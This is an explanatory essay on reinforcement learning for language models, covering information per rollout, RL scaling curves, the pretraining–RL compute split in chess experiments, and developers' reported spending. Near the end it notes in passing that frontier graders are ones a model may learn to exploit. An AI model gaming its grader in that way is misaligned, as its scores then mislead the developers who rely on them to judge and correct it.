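A pass/fail score supplies at most one bit of information per rollout, even though the RL update reaches every token in the rollout and can change billions of parameters. The direction of the update comes from text the model generated, and the score only determines whether the update makes that text more or less likely, and by how much. Because a pass/fail score has two possible values, it can only select between two updates.

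A limit on information does not limit how large an improvement can be, because even one bit can make a big difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of eight trained models adds at most three bits of information, and notes that a single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one.

DeepSeek's first reasoning run, for example, had 5.3 million rollouts, which gave at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, roughly the size of a novel in plain text. At 3 bits per token, pretraining had supplied about 8 million times as much, yet the run raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics fivefold.

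If RL adds so little information, a small number of parameters should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this by freezing an 8-billion-parameter model and training only a 3-million-parameter add-on, called an adapter. In one experiment the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the scores contained at most 320,000 bits. Training the adapter worked as well as training the whole model.

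Morris and colleagues went much further and trained only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. With RL, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised the score to only 83%, and imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

The researchers attribute this to worked solutions mixing useful reasoning with incidental wording, both of which imitation has to learn. In RL, incidental features appear about equally often in passing and failing rollouts, so their effects cancel out over many rollouts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, extends this argument to pretraining, where most of the information has little to do with any particular task. Ord accepts that bits differ in value and that, for example,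 a model learns little of use from the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

The 13-parameter result covers only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. In another experiment in the paper, the same model scored 88% on the school problems before any training, so part of the improvement from 76% may come from learning the expected answer format. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

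### Learning from the model's own mistakes

RL also trains the model in the situations its own actions lead to. A model that only imitates a stronger one gets no examples of how to recover from errors the stronger model wouldn't make. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares imitation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and RL to playing games without a coach and learning only who won.

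The article describes a method that combines the two. The model being trained, the student, writes the rollouts, and a teacher model scores every token. In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less compute.

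This experiment gives a rough idea of how much extra bits help. Scoring every token can give thousands of times more information per rollout, but it reduced compute by a factor of only 50 to 100, and part of that reduction came from shorter rollouts and smaller batches. Most of the extra information was evidently of little use for this task.

The method needs a teacher that can already do the task, and here RL had produced that teacher. Thinking Machines describes RL as spending most of its compute on searching for a good strategy. Copying the strategy once it has been found takes much less compute. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu et al., 2026) similarly recommends pass/fail rewards for strong models that can discover better behaviour, and token-level teaching to transfer that behaviour to smaller models. A developer whose model is already the best available has no better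 model to copy, so it still has to search.

### Skills that the text does not contain

The case for RL would be stronger if it could teach skills that are missing from pretraining text. RL can do this in principle, since it took DeepMind's Go systems well beyond human ability, but the evidence from language models is mixed.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) argues that RL mostly selects among things the model can already do. The researchers compared four RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics. The RL model's top token differed from the base model's at only 1–4% of positions, and it was nearly always among the base model's top five. Substituting the RL model's tokens at those positions gave the base model exactly the same accuracy as the RL model. This match was guaranteed, because the researchers had turned off random sampling, so replacing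 every differing token reproduced the RL model's answer.

In their other, more informative experiment, they trained models on a few hundred rollouts from the base model, using only the points where the base model was uncertain. This matched or beat full RL on six mathematics benchmarks with about a thousandth of the compute. For these models and benchmarks, full RL apparently used far more rollouts than necessary.

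Experiments on combining skills are more favorable to RL. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, including ones that needed new arrangements of the calculation.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL improved a model's performance on chains of three to five problems when the model had first been trained to imitate solutions to two-problem chains. Without that training, RL didn't help, even though the model could solve each problem separately. This conflicts with an earlier study, in which RL taught a model to combine skills it already had. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on which component skills the base model has and what stops it from combining them.

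RL can produce behaviour that no training text contains, but it has to start from tasks the model sometimes gets right. Developers therefore raise the pass rate before RL begins with "mid-training", which is further pretraining on text that resembles the target tasks.

Ord hypothesizes that RL's low information efficiency will limit the breadth of what models learn. Pretraining on text about all kinds of subjects improves a model in thousands of areas that developers didn't target, whereas RL mainly improves the skills they choose to train. DeepMind found that RL on one Atari game usually made its system worse at learning another. Developers can train on a wider range of tasks, but someone has to create those tasks.

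### Partial credit and written feedback

A grader can give more than one bit of information. If it runs ten tests and reports how many passed, there are 11 possible scores, which carry at most log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 bits. A score given as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Even 32 bits is little information for a rollout of 10,000 tokens.

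Partial credit is most useful when the model almost never succeeds. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes rewarding attempts for being close to the target, so that the model can learn before its first success.

Written feedback can contain much more information than a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses messages most RL systems discard, such as an error report about a division by zero on line 73. The method shows the message to the model and recalculates the probability of every token in the original attempt. The update then discourages tokens that have become less likely. This adds little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

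On competitive programming, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts. The researchers also tested it on science questions and tool use. The grader returned only a score on these tasks, so they showed the model one of its own successful attempts instead of an error message. The method averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Both methods received the same kind of scores, which suggests that GRPO wasn't using all the information available to it.

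RL can also reward a model before the end of a long task. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh et al., 2026) applies RL to ordinary pretraining text, rewarding the model for reasoning that helps it predict what comes next. This raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.8% to 61.3%. The limit of one bit per rollout applies to pass/fail grading, and other kinds of RL can exceed it.

### Bits per dollar

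At $2 per chip-hour and Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, DeepSeek's pretraining yielded about 8 million bits per dollar. Its first reasoning run yielded at most about 25 bits per dollar. But that run made the model far better at competition mathematics, and it cost only about $200,000, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining.

This means that bits per dollar can't be used to rank the two stages. It doesn't make RL the better purchase, because RL would have achieved almost nothing without the pretraining. The comparison is more useful for skills that require a lot of information, such as a new language or a large body of facts, which are far too expensive to teach with pass/fail RL.

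Longer tasks make each bit more expensive. Based on the earlier chip-time estimates for the hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters, a 10,000-token rollout would cost about 1.4 cents and a million-token rollout about $1.40, excluding the extra cost of attention. Those are also the lowest possible costs per bit, reached at a 50% pass rate. At a 1% pass rate, a bit from the million-token task would cost about $17. To find out whether a bit improves the model enough to justify its cost, developers have to measure performance as they add compute.

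## Measured returns to reinforcement learning compute

Researchers measure how much extra RL compute improves a model by training it for longer and plotting its score against compute. Frontier developers have published only a few of these curves. The rest of the evidence comes from controlled experiments on smaller models, whose results may not hold for the largest systems.

### OpenAI's curves

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, the competition for strong high-school mathematicians. One plots accuracy against RL compute, and the other against inference compute, which depends on how long the model reasons about each problem. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares their slopes. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with more RL and from about 20%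 to 80% with more inference:

RL: (66 − 33) ÷ 2 ≈ 17 points per tenfold increase

inference: (80 − 20) ÷ 2 = 30 points per tenfold increase

The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Matching the gain from a 100-fold rise in inference compute therefore takes about a 10,000-fold rise in RL compute.

A later OpenAI chart covering the training of o1 and o3 supports this estimate. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it, as the rule predicts (√10 ≈ 3.2). The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is also about threefold on two other benchmarks, which fits the rule only if OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold again. OpenAI hasn't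 disclosed whether it did.

Ord also compares RL with pretraining, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, equate a 100-fold increase in training compute with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. By the rule above, a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is worth a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute, so Ord thinks RL compute would have to grow that much to produce another gain the size of a GPT generation.

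Scaling RL still looked attractive at first because RL used so little compute that large increases barely raised the training total. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. If the two stages use equal compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers might get another jump or two from 10 or 100 times more RL, but that further scaling would then require large increases in total training compute.

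### What the curves leave out

Ord's exchange rate comes from the straight middle part of each curve, and it can't hold everywhere. If it did, a model with almost no RL could match one with 10,000 times as much by reasoning 100 times as long. More likely, extra reasoning stops helping the weaker model at some point, and RL raises the level at which that happens.

Ord compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. For responses of the same length, the older model's accuracy was only slightly below the newer model's trend. Most of the improvement came from the newer model's ability to use about 30 times as many tokens. Ord attributes this part of the gain to inference, but the model needed RL to use the extra tokens well.

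Both ways of assigning credit are consistent with the same facts, and the practical issue is who pays. A developer pays for RL once, whereas long answers cost money every time someone uses the model. As Ord argues, RL doesn't remove this recurring cost, but the cost may not be permanent. A developer can generate long solutions, keep the ones that pass a grader, and train the next model on them to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. Comparing two models from the same year can't show how far this will reduce the cost.

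The million-fold figure is much less well supported than the 10,000-fold one because it chains two uncertain conversions. If a 100-fold increase in training compute were equivalent to only a 100-fold increase in inference, the estimate would fall from 1,000,000 to 10,000. RL's low information per rollout doesn't support the higher figure either, because growing rollouts only halve the slope in the previous section's simple calculation, which again gives 10,000.

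The slope may also change, because developers could at first add compute more easily than new tasks, and a wider supply of tasks might improve the returns. The models in these comparisons may differ in ways other than RL. A mathematics benchmark also can't measure the value of skills that barely appear in pretraining text, such as operating software for hours. A developer could sensibly spend most of its compute on those skills even if RL were a poor way to raise AIME scores.

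### Reasoning for longer than in training

Models also differ in how much extra reasoning they can use. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that benefit from more inference compute only up to the amount they used in training from models that keep improving beyond it, an ability he calls "compute extrapolation".

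Tillman sets the boundary at an amount N such that tasks using N or less account for 99% of training compute, because a few unusually long training tasks could otherwise distort the comparison. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, and the slope compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict.

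Suppose a model trained on rollouts of up to 100,000 tokens scores 50% at that length, and its score has been rising 10 points with each tenfold increase in length. At a million tokens, it would score 60% if the gains continued at the same rate (a slope of 1), 55% if they continued at half that rate (a slope of 0.5), and 50% if they stopped (no extrapolation).

Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were close to the last case. He thinks laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can easily detect partial progress, as in mathematics. This is an informed guess, because outsiders don't know how much compute developers use on each training task.

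If he is right, the cost argument against RL is weaker. A developer could train on 100,000-token rollouts, at about 14 cents each on the earlier estimate, and still offer customers useful million-token reasoning without paying for rollouts of that length throughout training. Extrapolation would also make Ord's exchange rate less stable, since the same amount of RL could make much more inference worthwhile.

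### A curve with a ceiling

Ord presumes that OpenAI's straight lines are the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted the whole shape in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200. Their formula for the pass rate R after an amount of compute C is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B determines how steeply the curve climbs.

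Consider a hypothetical run with a ceiling of 65% and an exponent of 1.7, both close to the values for the researchers' largest run. Its assumed starting pass rate is 25%, and its assumed midpoint is 5,000 chip-hours.

| Chip-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 45% | |
| 10,000 | 56% | 11 points |
| 20,000 | 62% | 6 points |
| 40,000 | 64% | 2 points |
| 80,000 | 65% | 1 point |

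The largest run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours, and the rest of the run followed the prediction closely. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training set. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of each other, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

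In other runs, they tested which design choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model approach it sooner.

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Rule for limiting extreme probability ratios | Higher ceiling when added to the basic recipe |
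| Higher precision in the final layer | Higher ceiling when added to the basic recipe |
| Continuous asynchronous generation | Speed |
| Method of scaling advantages | Little effect |

The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it for the largest run. When they undid one choice at a time, the ceiling hardly changed and most of the differences were in speed. For example, going back to the older rule for probability ratios lowered the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77. The choices seem to overlap, so removing one does little harm while the others remain. But the precision fix helped again on a larger mixture-of-experts model, which is a reason to keep choices that look redundant in a small test.

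A short test can also lead researchers to pick the wrong method, because small batches and short rollouts look better at first but fall behind later. Returns depend on the method, so Ord's slopes describe the methods OpenAI used for o1 and o3, and a better method could produce a different curve from the same compute.

### Why pretraining curves look different

Pretraining loss follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute removes about the same percentage of the loss. The corresponding formula for a pass rate is

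R(C) = A − D ÷ C^B

with D as a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried this on their largest run, using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 chip-hours. It predicted a ceiling of 100%, when the model was in fact levelling off near 65%. Leaving out the data before 5,000 chip-hours changed the prediction to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times.

The formulas nevertheless agree at high compute. Once C is much larger than C_mid, the S-curve becomes approximately

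R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀) × C_mid^B ÷ C^B

which is a power law with D = (A − R₀) × C_mid^B. The two differ in the early and middle parts of training, which matter most to a researcher trying to predict a long run from a short one.

Part of the difference between RL and pretraining comes from the choice of measure, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and earlier researchers had used similar S-curves for other bounded scores. The ceiling also belongs to one model trained repeatedly on one set of about 53,000 problems. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. These results therefore don't show that RL has a limit that pretraining lacks.

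### Larger models and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied the effect of model size more systematically. They trained 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which runs from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For the share of test problems a model fails, L, they fitted

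log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

Here N is the model's size, E(N) sets its starting level, and the coefficient k measures how quickly the model learns. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut failures by about a fifth, for instance from 50% to 40%. The coefficient k rises with model size towards a limit, K_max, and reaches half that limit at size N₀.

A fit to the models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the learning speed of the 72-billion-parameter model well. Increasing model size helped less beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the larger one at first because each of its steps used less compute, so it could take more of them. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, though they scored lower than the other models of similar size.

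This formula has no ceiling, so with enough compute it would predict zero failures. The longer runs of Khatri and colleagues leveled off, which suggests that Tan and colleagues measured the climbing part of an S-curve. Their evidence for the limit on learning speed is also sparse for the largest models, because only one of their Qwen models has more than 32 billion parameters.

The researchers kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied how often each problem appeared. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting. Developers can therefore get a lot of training out of each task they build.

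However, the gains from training on mathematics were narrow. Results improved on easier and harder mathematics benchmarks but hardly at all on programming or science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer that wants broad improvement would have to run RL in many fields, so a curve for one field understates the compute required.

### Dividing a budget between problems and attempts

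The return also depends on how a developer divides its rollouts. Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget and then levels off. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared easy problems, which the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, with hard ones, which it solved at most about 6% of the time.

More attempts helped on easy problems by making the model more consistent and improving its worst results, and on hard problems by letting it find rare successes. At a 1% success rate, 512 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success, compared with 15% for the groups of 16 in the earlier example.

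Extra attempts per problem leave less compute for updating the model. With fewer attempts, the model improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. When the researchers fixed the total number of attempts per step, covering more problems worked best with a small compute budget, while making more attempts at each problem worked better with a larger one.

Khatri and colleagues found that this division hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts per problem, whereas Cheng and colleagues tried up to 2,048. The best number of attempts also depended on the model and the problems, and it levelled off at a lower value for the hard set than for the easy one. The results are more useful for deciding which way to adjust a budget than for choosing fixed settings.

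### The whole pipeline in chess

All of these experiments start from a finished base model, so they can't show whether the same compute would have improved the model more in pretraining. Answering that requires varying both stages, which would be far too expensive with frontier models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both stages using chess.

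In pretraining, small language models learned to predict moves in chess games that people had played on Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, from a vocabulary of 81. In the next stage, the models learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, they attempted chess puzzles with a single correct line of play, and scored 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

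RL at this scale takes little enough compute to repeat many times. For a model with 50 million parameters, 2,000 RL steps took about 160 chip-hours on Nvidia's H200. The researchers ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They counted 6 FLOPs per parameter per token for pretraining and 10 for RL.

In the raw results, the best runs at small total compute budgets used almost all their compute for pretraining, because a weak starting model gained little from RL. RL's share in the best runs grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

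### Fitting the joint law

Most of the runs were too short to reach a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues used a straight line as an approximation to the climbing part of the S-curve:

R = R_ref + b × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

C_RL is the RL compute in FLOPs, and R_ref is the pass rate at 10^20 FLOPs of RL. The slope b is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in C_RL. R_ref and b were fitted for every run, using puzzles of medium difficulty. The next step was to look for properties of the pretrained model that would predict them.

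Pretraining loss predicted R_ref very well. With L now standing for that loss, their formula is approximately

R_ref = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

If longer pretraining lowers the loss from 0.55 to 0.50, for example, the pass rate after 10^20 FLOPs of RL rises from 14% to 24%. The loss predicted results after a lot of RL better than it predicted results before any RL.

The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute depended mainly on the number of pretraining tokens. Ten times as many tokens raised that gain by roughly 1.7 percentage points, and model size had a smaller effect. More pretraining therefore gives a model a higher score for a given amount of RL and also increases the gain from further RL.

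Combining the two parts gives the joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

Here f is the formula for R_ref, and g predicts the slope from model size N and pretraining tokens T. A separate pretraining scaling law predicts L from N and T, so the researchers can estimate the result of a training plan without carrying it out.

To test the law, they predicted each run's result from the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points, or 1.0 when they used the measured pretraining loss instead of a predicted one. The slope was harder to predict than R_ref. The law also did well on a few runs at two new model sizes, 32 and 410 million parameters, both within the range of the original four.

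### The best split

To find the best plan for a given compute budget, the researchers considered 13 model sizes and about 400 ways of dividing the compute. In each plan, RL got the compute not used for pretraining or the imitation stage. They then used the law to predict each plan's pass rate.

RL's share in the best plans rose with the budget, from about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was. The exact percentages matter less than the direction, because plans with a wide range of RL shares came within half a percentage point of the best pass rate. That whole range moved upward as the budget grew.

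RL's share of the budget may rise because, for a model of fixed size, pretraining's returns eventually fall faster than RL's. RL's gains are logarithmic, so doubling RL compute halves the gain from the next FLOP. In the pretraining law, the part of the loss that depends on data is proportional to 1/T^0.68, so doubling the tokens divides the loss reduction from the next token by 2^1.68, or about 3.2. Moving to a larger model makes pretraining more useful again, which may be why the share rises only slowly.

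These are shares of FLOPs. On the earlier central estimate, a FLOP in RL takes about 2.4 times as much chip time as one in pretraining, so 28% of the FLOPs would take about 48% of the chip-hours. Under the law, a developer that wanted the best result per chip-hour should instead give RL roughly 28% of the chip-hours, which is only about 14% of the FLOPs. Because RL's gains are logarithmic, the extra chip time per FLOP reduces the number of FLOPs RL gets from a given budget but barely changes the best share of the budget to give it.

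The better use of compute also depends on the goal. RL made the models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but it did little to raise the larger models' chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining was often better for that second goal.

The model's moves help explain the difference. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also reinforced wrong moves, and once a wrong move has a high probability, the model is less likely to find the right one in 16 tries.

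### From chess to frontier models

Shen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They ran RL from 14 pretraining checkpoints, taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted a better result after RL, and checkpoints trained on more tokens improved faster. This is good evidence that the relationship isn't specific to chess. But they tested only one model size, so the results don't show how the best split of compute between pretraining and RL changes as models grow.

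The chess percentages can't be applied to frontier models, because the largest budget in the search was 10^21 FLOPs and pretraining the 40-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 3,600 times as much. Even within the search, the law was less reliable at the largest size tested. When the researchers left out all the runs at one size and predicted them from the others, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 for the largest.

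Loss fell much faster with additional data in the chess models than it does in language models, with an exponent of about 0.68 instead of 0.28. Doubling the tokens therefore divides the benefit of the next one by about 2.4 in language, compared with 3.2 in chess. Because the benefit of more pretraining would shrink more slowly in language, RL's share of compute might also rise more slowly. A shortage of good text would have the opposite effect, and the chess experiments had enough games to avoid that problem.

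The RL was also unusually easy, because each response was at most 3,072 tokens long and the grader always had the correct move. Frontier developers train on tasks that can take hours, with graders that a model may learn to exploit. They also want one model to do many things, while a chess model's pretraining and RL both train the same skill.

An error in the experiment could have affected the trend across model sizes. The researchers accidentally left out a setting that helps models handle texts longer than those in pretraining. Correcting this improved results after the imitation stage, especially for the smaller models. The researchers didn't repeat the RL runs with the correction, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between small and large models would remain.

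## What developers have spent on each stage

In the chess experiments, the best training plans gave RL 20–28% of the compute. The available figures for commercial models range from under 2% of pretraining compute to several times as much. But few developers have published figures, and they don't all measure the same thing. Some report compute for RL alone and others for all post-training, and several give a ratio without saying whether it refers to FLOPs, chip-hours or money.

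### From o1 to DeepSeek-V3.2

OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show only relative amounts of RL compute. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the company gave no absolute figures.

Epoch AI's rough estimate is that RL for DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs, generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining the V3 base model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in January 2025 that developers were spending around $1 million per model on this kind of training.

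DeepSeek's later disclosures don't fit the estimate. Its first reasoning run made about 5.3 million rollouts of at most 65,536 tokens each, so it generated at most 350 billion tokens. It used about 101,000 chip-hours, 4% as many as pretraining. Even at the H800's full 16-bit speed, which RL falls far short of, that would come to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOPs. The released R1 went through further rounds of RL, but the final one had only 1,700 steps, compared with 10,400 in the first run, so the later rounds probably don't make up the difference.

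The disclosed details allow a better estimate. Since rollouts grew to about 9,000 tokens during the run, 6,000 is a reasonable guess for the average. With 37 billion active parameters and 10 FLOPs per parameter per token, the run took

(5.3 × 10^6) × 6,000 × 10 × (3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs

That is about 0.4% of the FLOPs used in pretraining, while the run's share of chip-hours is ten times as large. It implies a utilisation of about 3%, within the lower of the two ranges that Denain and Wu assume for RL. Epoch AI's older estimate is 50 times higher, so guesses about o1 or o3 that start from it may be far too high.

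xAI announced Grok 4 in July 2025 and said it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. This could mean that the two stages used similar amounts of compute, or only that they used similar numbers of chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million but doesn't divide it between the stages. If they cost the same, RL took about $250 million, more than a thousand times the cost of DeepSeek's first reasoning run.

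DeepSeek's spending rose more slowly. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company put its post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. This is higher than the 4% for the first reasoning run, but the newer figure covers all post-training, not just RL.

### Composer and other models from 2026

Cursor, a much smaller company that makes an AI code editor, made the clearest claim that post-training has overtaken pretraining. In *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor says it built the coding model from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but scaled RL "20x further", and that post-training compute "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". Cursor had released Composer 1.5 by 12 February 2026, the date of Digital Applied's guide, *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026).

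Cursor counted all post-training, so its statement doesn't show that RL alone used more compute than pretraining. The company didn't name the base model, give a number for either stage or say what unit it used. If nearly all of the post-training was RL, and "20x" refers to compute, RL for Composer 1 used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can overtake pretraining much more easily with a small base model than with a very large one, so the ratio between them means little without the size of the base model. At $2 per chip-hour, a developer could match the chip-hours of DeepSeek V3's pretraining for about $5 million. Matching a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOPs on the same chips, at 15–35% utilisation, would cost $160 million to $370 million.

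Cursor may also not have paid for the pretraining. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush explains that the next model started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued pretraining it on a data mix that emphasised code, then applied RL. It found that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL, as in the chess experiments. Moonshot paid for nearly all of Composer 2's original pretraining, so RL could take up a large part of Cursor's training budget even if it used only a small share of the model's total compute.

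Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied (2026) repeats an estimate by the education company DataCamp that Cursor's post-training used about 85% of the model's total compute, or about 5.7 times as much as everything else combined. "Post-training" here may include further pretraining on code.

Reflection AI's Beam, from 2026, used 80 million production rollouts in RL. If they averaged 20,000 tokens each, RL took about 11% as many FLOPs as pretraining, not counting the text the model read from its tools. RL would have used as many FLOPs as pretraining if the average were about 176,000 tokens.

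| Date | Model | Compute relative to pretraining | What the figure covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model trained on preferences | Under 2% | RL, in FLOPs | Developer's disclosure |
| September 2024 | o1 | Unknown | | No disclosure |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's first reasoning model | 4% | RL, in chip-hours | Developer's disclosure |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's first reasoning model | About 0.4% | RL, in FLOPs | Calculation with an assumed rollout length |
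| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | RL, in cost | Epoch AI's early estimate, probably too high |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | "Pretraining scale" | RL, unit unclear | Developer's statement |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | All post-training, in cost | Developer's disclosure |
| By February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | All post-training, unit unclear | Developer's statement |
| By May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | About 570% | All of Cursor's training, perhaps | Second-hand outside estimate |
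| 2026 | Beam | About 11% | RL, in FLOPs | Calculation with an assumed rollout length |

The rows mix companies, units and definitions, so they don't form a single trend. Only DeepSeek has disclosed comparable figures at two dates, though its later figure covers more kinds of training.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke OpenAI's pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute. It very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Epoch AI attributes the drop mainly to RL.

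Until late 2024, by its account, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made additional post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using them could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. It gives an illustration with round numbers:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
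|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. It should be largest in mathematics and programming, where graders can check answers, and smaller for knowledge of obscure facts, which RL is poor at teaching.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or kept training a smaller model until it had used as much compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time for the extra experiments and data that either option would have needed. Experiments are slower on a larger model because each rollout takes longer. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model also costs less to serve to users, though Epoch AI is unsure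 how much this mattered.

This account is an inference from outside the company, but it is consistent with SemiAnalysis' view that OpenAI spent about 18 months improving models built on GPT-4o. The account also implies that the drop was temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, after which each further increase would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but testing the prediction would require knowing how much compute was used to train it.

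Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. It bases this on OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### How little of the budget goes to final runs

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They matched each period's spending with models released a quarter later, since companies pay for training some months before a release.

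| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

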